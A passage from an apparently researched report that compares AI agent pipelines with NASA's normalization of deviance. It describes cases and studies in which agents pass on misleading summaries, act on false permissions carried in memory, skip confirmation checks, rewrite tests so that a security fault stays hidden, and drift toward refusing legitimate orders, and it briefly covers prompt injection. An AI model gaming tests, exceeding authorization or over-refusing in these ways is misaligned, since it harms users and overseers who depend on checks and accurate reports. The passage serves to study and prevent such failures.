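| 1. Tester | "Restored the backup in 3 of 3 trials, all on the small test database. The full database is untested. Keep the old server until someone has restored it." | The detailed logs |
| 2. Compaction | "Backup restore works, 3 of 3 trials on the test database. Full database still to check." | The instruction to keep the server |
| 3. Manager | "Backups verified, 3 of 3 trials passed." | The size of the database and the unfinished check |
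| 4. Reviewer | "All checks complete. Approved to delete the old server." | Any sign that a check was missing |

The trial results reach the reviewer intact, but their scope, the remaining work and the action that had to wait are lost. The manager's sentence is the first misleading one, though it is defensible because the tests did pass. The reviewer could ask about the larger database only if it already suspected that one existed.

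The case studies in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for compaction, show that to continue properly, an agent may need not only the facts but also a record of how certain they are and what still needs checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that failed much like the one in the example. The pipeline's later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

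As with the levels at NASA, a caveat's chances of surviving each step of a pipeline are probably not independent, because the same model often makes every call. If it treats a caveat as minor in the second call, it may well do the same in the third.

### Fields, records and reviewers

The most direct remedy is to give the caveat its own field in the handoff. The tester's form could have one field for untested conditions and another for actions that must wait. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, attaching to each fact a list of the audiences allowed to see it. Leaks fell to zero in 48 trials for both of their main models. Merely instructing the models to preserve the rules still left leaks in 58 of 288 trials for GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 for DeepSeek.

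However, the researchers had filled in these lists themselves, with the right answers. When they reversed the entries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 trials. More realistic errors caused fewer leaks. The two models leaked in two and three trials when 5 percent of the labels were wrong, and in 11 and 15 when 30 percent were wrong. How well such a field works therefore depends on how accurately it is filled in. NASA's criticality label was a field of this kind, and it was often wrong for the field joint.

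A simpler step is to keep the original request. The compaction method in *RECAP* places the original instructions next to each new summary, so a rule stated at the start cannot disappear. This would have preserved the three rules in the programming tasks, but not the tester's caveat, which arose during the work, or an instruction that a user added later.

Passing on the full record would preserve all of these, and Liu's results are the best evidence for doing so. But access to the full record evidently does not guarantee that an agent will use it well. The single agent in the study by Wang and colleagues had the full record and still leaked more often. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file that the agent could consult after compaction, but this did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark.

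These findings are compatible, because a full record helps a writer find a pattern that nobody has noticed yet, while an explicit field preserves a condition that somebody has already recognized. A pipeline that faces both problems probably needs both the record and the field. Full records are not always practical, though. Liu's writers could read every earlier life because the worlds were small, but pipelines use compaction because the history has outgrown the context window.

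A reviewer with a wider view is the remedy with the least evidence behind it. Shen and colleagues state that simple review steps did not close the ethics gap, but they give no detailed results. Their software reviewers could apparently already look beyond the work they were approving, but they mostly ran existing tests.

Li and colleagues tested a related idea by adding an agent that summarized everything the others had said in each round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 4 to 24 percent, but it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 71 percent. The added agent can't summarize facts that no other agent has mentioned.

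A different procedure worked better for GPT-4.1. Over two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it also had to state what remained uncertain. Accuracy rose from below 18 percent to between 73 and 80 percent for all three models tested. Assigning one agent to disagree was less dependable. On a smaller set of tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent.

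In the backup example, this suggests that the reviewer should receive the tester's original report and have to list every unfinished check before approving a deletion. A reviewer given only "Backups verified" could follow the same procedure correctly and find nothing to list.

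## Whether AI pipelines can come to treat warnings as normal, 2025 to 2026

A pipeline can lose a caveat in a single run, but normalization of deviance takes longer because one decision has to change the standard for the next. The table breaks the cycle Vaughan described at NASA into parts that software might also have.

| What normalization needs | At NASA | Possible counterpart in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
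| A standard set in advance | No O-ring damage | A rule, a test or an alarm threshold |
| A breach that somebody notices | A charred ring | A failed test or an alarm |
| A reinterpretation of the breach | "Allowable" erosion | A note or label that marks it as harmless |
| A record that carries this forward | Readiness charts and the experience base | Memory, summaries, prompts, thresholds or training data |
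| Survival read as evidence | 24 safe flights | A finished task or a good rating |
| Pressure to continue | The launch schedule | Instructions or rewards for finishing without interruptions |

Many pipelines have standards, breaches and pressure to finish. Whether they can drift depends mostly on the record.

### Repetition without drift

If a pipeline's models, prompts and code never change, and it saves nothing from one run for the next, it is as likely to accept a given breach on the thousandth run as on the first. It may still be badly wrong every time.

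Repetition is still dangerous even when runs are independent. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one failure in *N* independent runs as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance of failure in each run. If *p* is 5 percent, a failure is more likely than not after 14 runs. But the fourteenth run is no riskier than the first, whereas later reviewers at NASA accepted damage that earlier ones would probably have questioned.

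A precedent can also form within a single run. Tian and colleagues studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model elsewhere. In one task, the small model went through a queue of ten files to delete, but had to keep the seventh because it was under a legal hold. The third file was ordinary in one version of the queue, while in the other it had been under a legal hold that was later lifted, so deleting it was correct.

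Correctly deleting the third file made the models more likely to delete the seventh. Across this and two similar tasks, the worst-affected model's violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 episodes. Violations rose for all 13 models, though for two of them the increase could have been chance. These figures come from whichever settings showed the largest effect. When the researchers edited the history so that the model had skipped the third item, it became more likely to skip the seventh too. It seems to have copied its earlier decision instead of checking the new item's status.

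These models used precedent much more crudely than NASA did. NASA's engineers knew that a ring had burned and argued that the joint could tolerate it, while most of the models, when asked, labeled the protected item as allowed. The models' precedent also disappears at the end of the session unless something saves it.

### Exceptions that become rules

Many agents now save notes for later sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. A grading model rated 93 percent of 599 such notes as broader than what the user had said.

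The researchers then gave the agents these notes in new sessions with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66 to 81 percent of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35 to 58 percent. Without the notes, both models acted without the check in less than 1 percent of episodes.

Another of their experiments is closer to the O-ring case. Agents spent ten sessions on programs with correct code but outdated tests, where the right repair was to update the test. They then worked on 50 broken safeguards whose tests were correct. In 82 percent of episodes with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3 percent of episodes without memory.

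One of these safeguards gave unknown users an administrator's powers, including deletion. Across five models, agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 episodes. In 30 of those 33, the new test required that an unknown user be able to delete, so it would fail if a developer later fixed the fault. NASA called O-ring erosion "allowable" but never required it. The new test also stays with the code, where it could mislead a later agent that has no memory.

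Still, this resembles normalization but differs in two ways. The agents' first decisions were correct, and they then applied a good rule in the wrong place. The change also took only one earlier session, rather than a long series of small steps, to make Sonnet 4.6 hide the fault in 52 percent of episodes. The effect depends on the model. On a separate benchmark that tempts agents to cheat, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent, but raised the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, only from 18 to 19 percent.

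### When success counts as evidence

The customer-service simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest experiment to Vaughan's cycle. An agent handled 100 rounds of requests and saved its actions along with the customers' ratings. The safety of its answers to test questions stayed about the same until round 60, when it collapsed. At some point in the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

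This simulation had a breach, a record and a success that counted as evidence. But the change was sudden, and the result comes from one simulation with an older model and ten test questions at each checkpoint. It shows that one rewarded mistake can become a precedent, but it doesn't show that agents gradually accept worse mistakes.

Shao and colleagues also report that a coding agent refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests at first but only 54.4 percent after three rounds of saving strategies from programming tasks. However, the tasks were ordinary, so the agent had apparently not learned to tolerate any particular breach. It may just have followed its saved strategies too readily. When the researchers told it to treat these strategies as references rather than rules, refusals rose to 66.9 percent.

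Some memory systems are designed to learn from success. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes one that revises a memory's importance based on outcomes. It warns that this design could make a harmful memory come up more often if the memory keeps appearing in successful runs, but it does not measure the effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with memory, gives the example of an agent that saves a user's confirmation that caffeine relieved a headache as experience.

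Errors in an agent's saved records can affect its later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents did worse when they saved their own flawed work than when they saved error-free examples. In an early experiment described in *Hippo* (2026), an agent saved a lesson from a task whose correct answer was "N/A". It then gave that answer on three related tasks and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version succeeded every time, but the researchers had made two changes, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

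*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) better isolated the record's effect. When researchers removed a wrong lesson, the error it encouraged fell from 50 to 30 percent of runs, so the lesson contributed to the error but was not its only cause. *StateWise* (2026) found that one wrong record could lead to unsafe actions, and that deleting it was only a partial fix because the agent also needed the correct information.

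An error might outlast the record that introduced it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) suggest in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a wrong rule shapes an agent's actions, and the agent then derives a new rule from the log of those actions. They found associations between older and newer rules, which fit this idea but do not prove it. Their remedy is to keep the logs and results, write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. This method beat a memory of saved rules in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the benchmarks measured task success, not safety.

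### Permissions that nobody gave

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied the records that agents keep of who may do what. In one of their cases, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent that keeps the record adds refreshments to the permission, and a second agent, which sees only the record, places a forbidden order.

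The second agent carried out 0.8 percent of forbidden requests when the first agent wrote a structured record from the full history, and 27.7 percent when the first agent kept updating its previous record instead. If a record wrongly showed a permission, the second agent acted on it in 99 percent of trials. Rebuilding the record from the full history after every three updates cut the share of forbidden requests carried out to 4.3 percent. This fits Liu's finding that repeated summarizing causes most of the loss in handoffs.

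Cerruti and colleagues also tested whether past actions would become precedents, which should have increased forbidden actions. For three rounds, they added the second agent's decisions to the history from which the first agent updated its record. Forbidden actions rose by less than three percentage points compared with a control, while legitimate actions fell by 14.3 points. The first agent wrongly treated the history as a source of authority, creating 171 permissions that cited nothing else, compared with 4 in the control, but the system drifted mainly toward refusing. However, the test lasted only three rounds, whereas the shuttle took years to reach its worst erosion.

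In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Wenhui Chu looked for false permissions in the summaries that agents write at compaction. The study tested small open models on made-up office and coding tasks. In 2,138 summaries from new tasks, two AI readers confirmed false permissions in 0.1 percent of one model's summaries and 1.3 percent of the other's. False restrictions were more common, at 1.2 and 2.4 percent. The true rates may be higher, because the readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Most false permissions came from an approval that someone had withdrawn or a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything.

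To test whether these sentences mattered, Chu restarted agents from the moment of compaction and replaced the false permission with neutral filler. The agents then took unauthorized actions in 7 of 120 runs, down from 24. Replacing other sentences made no real difference (25 of 120), and agents with the full history took no unauthorized actions.

The drop from 24 to 7 is a post hoc result, because Chu decided to combine two sets of runs after seeing them. Neither set was statistically significant alone, and all the improvement came from one model. A later set also showed a drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, but that could easily have been chance.

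In Chu's main pre-specified test, removing false restrictions had no significant effect. A follow-up planned after that result showed a fragile effect. The firmest results come from two later pre-specified tests, in which Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' instructions with one explaining where approval requirements come from. The share of summaries containing false restrictions then fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent on the original tasks, and from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new ones.

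Both studies suggest that errors in an agent's records can make it too cautious as well as too bold. That differs from the O-ring limit, which only rose. But Chu tested only one compaction at a time, so the study cannot show whether a false permission would grow over repeated compactions.

Chu cites a report in which OpenAI found that 2.15 percent of one model's training summaries and 0.27 percent of another's contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

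### Edited prompts and self-training

Some agents can also rewrite their own instructions. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 of agents that had lasting memory and could edit their own instruction files. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, and unsafe practices sometimes spread from one agent to another. The test was meant to find weaknesses and did not measure how often they occurred, so it cannot show whether the agents' instructions became looser over time.

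Shao and colleagues used a program to revise a coding pipeline over 20 rounds to improve its test scores. The pipeline's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The final version combined three generated answers, and this step sometimes favored a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. Safety declined without any normalization of deviance, because the scores did not measure safety and there was no warning to explain away.

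In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, safety declined more gradually. Models became less safe over 200 steps of training on problems they had made up themselves, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training reversed only a little of the decline.

None of these studies tested training on a company's logs of successful work, which would be closer to what happened at NASA. A run that broke a rule without causing harm might go into such a log as a success, and the next model would learn from it.

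### An alarm that gets harder to set off

A few lines of ordinary code can also cause a pipeline to drift. In this invented example, an agent proposes deletions, and a monitor gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 sets off an alarm, and a person then decides whether to go ahead. To reduce interruptions, the company adds a rule that if a deletion sets off the alarm but turns out to be harmless, the threshold rises to that deletion's score.

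| Deletion | Risk score | Threshold | Result | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 50 | Alarm, approved, no harm | 56 |
| 2 | 63 | 56 | Alarm, approved, no harm | 63 |
| 3 | 71 | 63 | Alarm, approved, no harm | 71 |
| 4 | 70 | 71 | No alarm | 71 |

Suppose that the first three deletions really had a 4, 7 and 10 percent chance of destroying data the company needed. The chance that all three would turn out harmless is

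0.96 × 0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80

So four times out of five, the threshold reaches 71 without any trouble. The fourth deletion, which has about a 10 percent chance of destroying needed data, goes through without human review. After seven such deletions, the company has probably lost needed data.

The rule treats near-misses as false alarms. Raising a threshold can be sensible after enough false alarms, but this rule does so after a single harmless deletion. By the same calculation as for the shuttle's safe flights, it takes 29 harmless deletions in a row to rule out a 10 percent risk with 95 percent confidence.

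Apparently nobody has published a study of whether the thresholds in real AI pipelines rise this way, but some systems do learn from people's responses to alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes one that learns from security analysts' preferences and updates itself periodically.

### Drift in the people who run the software

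Even if the software never changes, the people running it may come to trust it too much. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued this in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on Embrace The Red. He is particularly concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time", and "temporary" shortcuts become the usual way of working. Willison (2025), in a short post about the essay with the same title, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

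Rehberger points out that companies sell agents while warning customers that those agents could compromise their computers. This shows that the companies accept a known risk, but not that they accept more risk than they used to. Showing an increase would require dated records of which actions people used to check and when they stopped checking them.

Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies as a whole. They argue that these companies face pressure to release products, treat past releases as proof of safety, separate safety staff from decision makers, and have too much influence over their own oversight. In their view, each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next.

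Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence, which includes resignations by safety researchers and changes to companies' safety policies, also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest comparing successive versions of a company's safety policy. If the changes follow new safety findings, the company is probably learning, and if they follow moves by competitors, it is probably normalizing risk.

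That is a useful test, but a company might get new safety results in the same month that a rival releases a model. A recorded breach, a decision to accept it and a later decision that cites that acceptance would be stronger evidence. Barkett and colleagues do not trace such a sequence at any AI company.

A company could check whether its software or its reviewers have drifted by rerunning a fixed set of cases that contain known breaches. The software has drifted if it flags fewer of the cases than it did six months ago, and the reviewers have drifted if they approve more of them even though the software flags just as many.

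### Deference without a career

Agents have shown some behavior similar to that of the people in the Challenger case. In the team experiments, an agent approved a harmful plan, apparently out of deference, and others stopped writing to agents that objected, in what looks like exclusion. The agents studied by Liang and colleagues also gave way to a user who complained about being asked for confirmation, somewhat as Thiokol gave way to an annoyed customer.

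The evidence on pressure is mixed. When Cerruti and colleagues added messages about urgency and high stakes, the rate of forbidden actions hardly changed in purchasing and cybersecurity tasks but rose by six percentage points in finance. The rate of legitimate actions fell by 16 to 26 points, perhaps because the messages also gave reasons to do something else.

None of these studies shows anything like fear for one's career. Robert Lund had a job to lose when he changed his recommendation. An agent may give in because its training rewarded agreement. That could look the same in a transcript but would need a different remedy.

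Models also do not show fatigue. Tian and colleagues note that models can use a long prompt less reliably than a short one, but they do not carry tiredness from one call to the next. The people who answer the alarms do get tired, and according to the survey of alert screening, security analysts' fatigue peaks at shift changes. If a system learns from the alarms that people dismiss, their fatigue could still affect the software.
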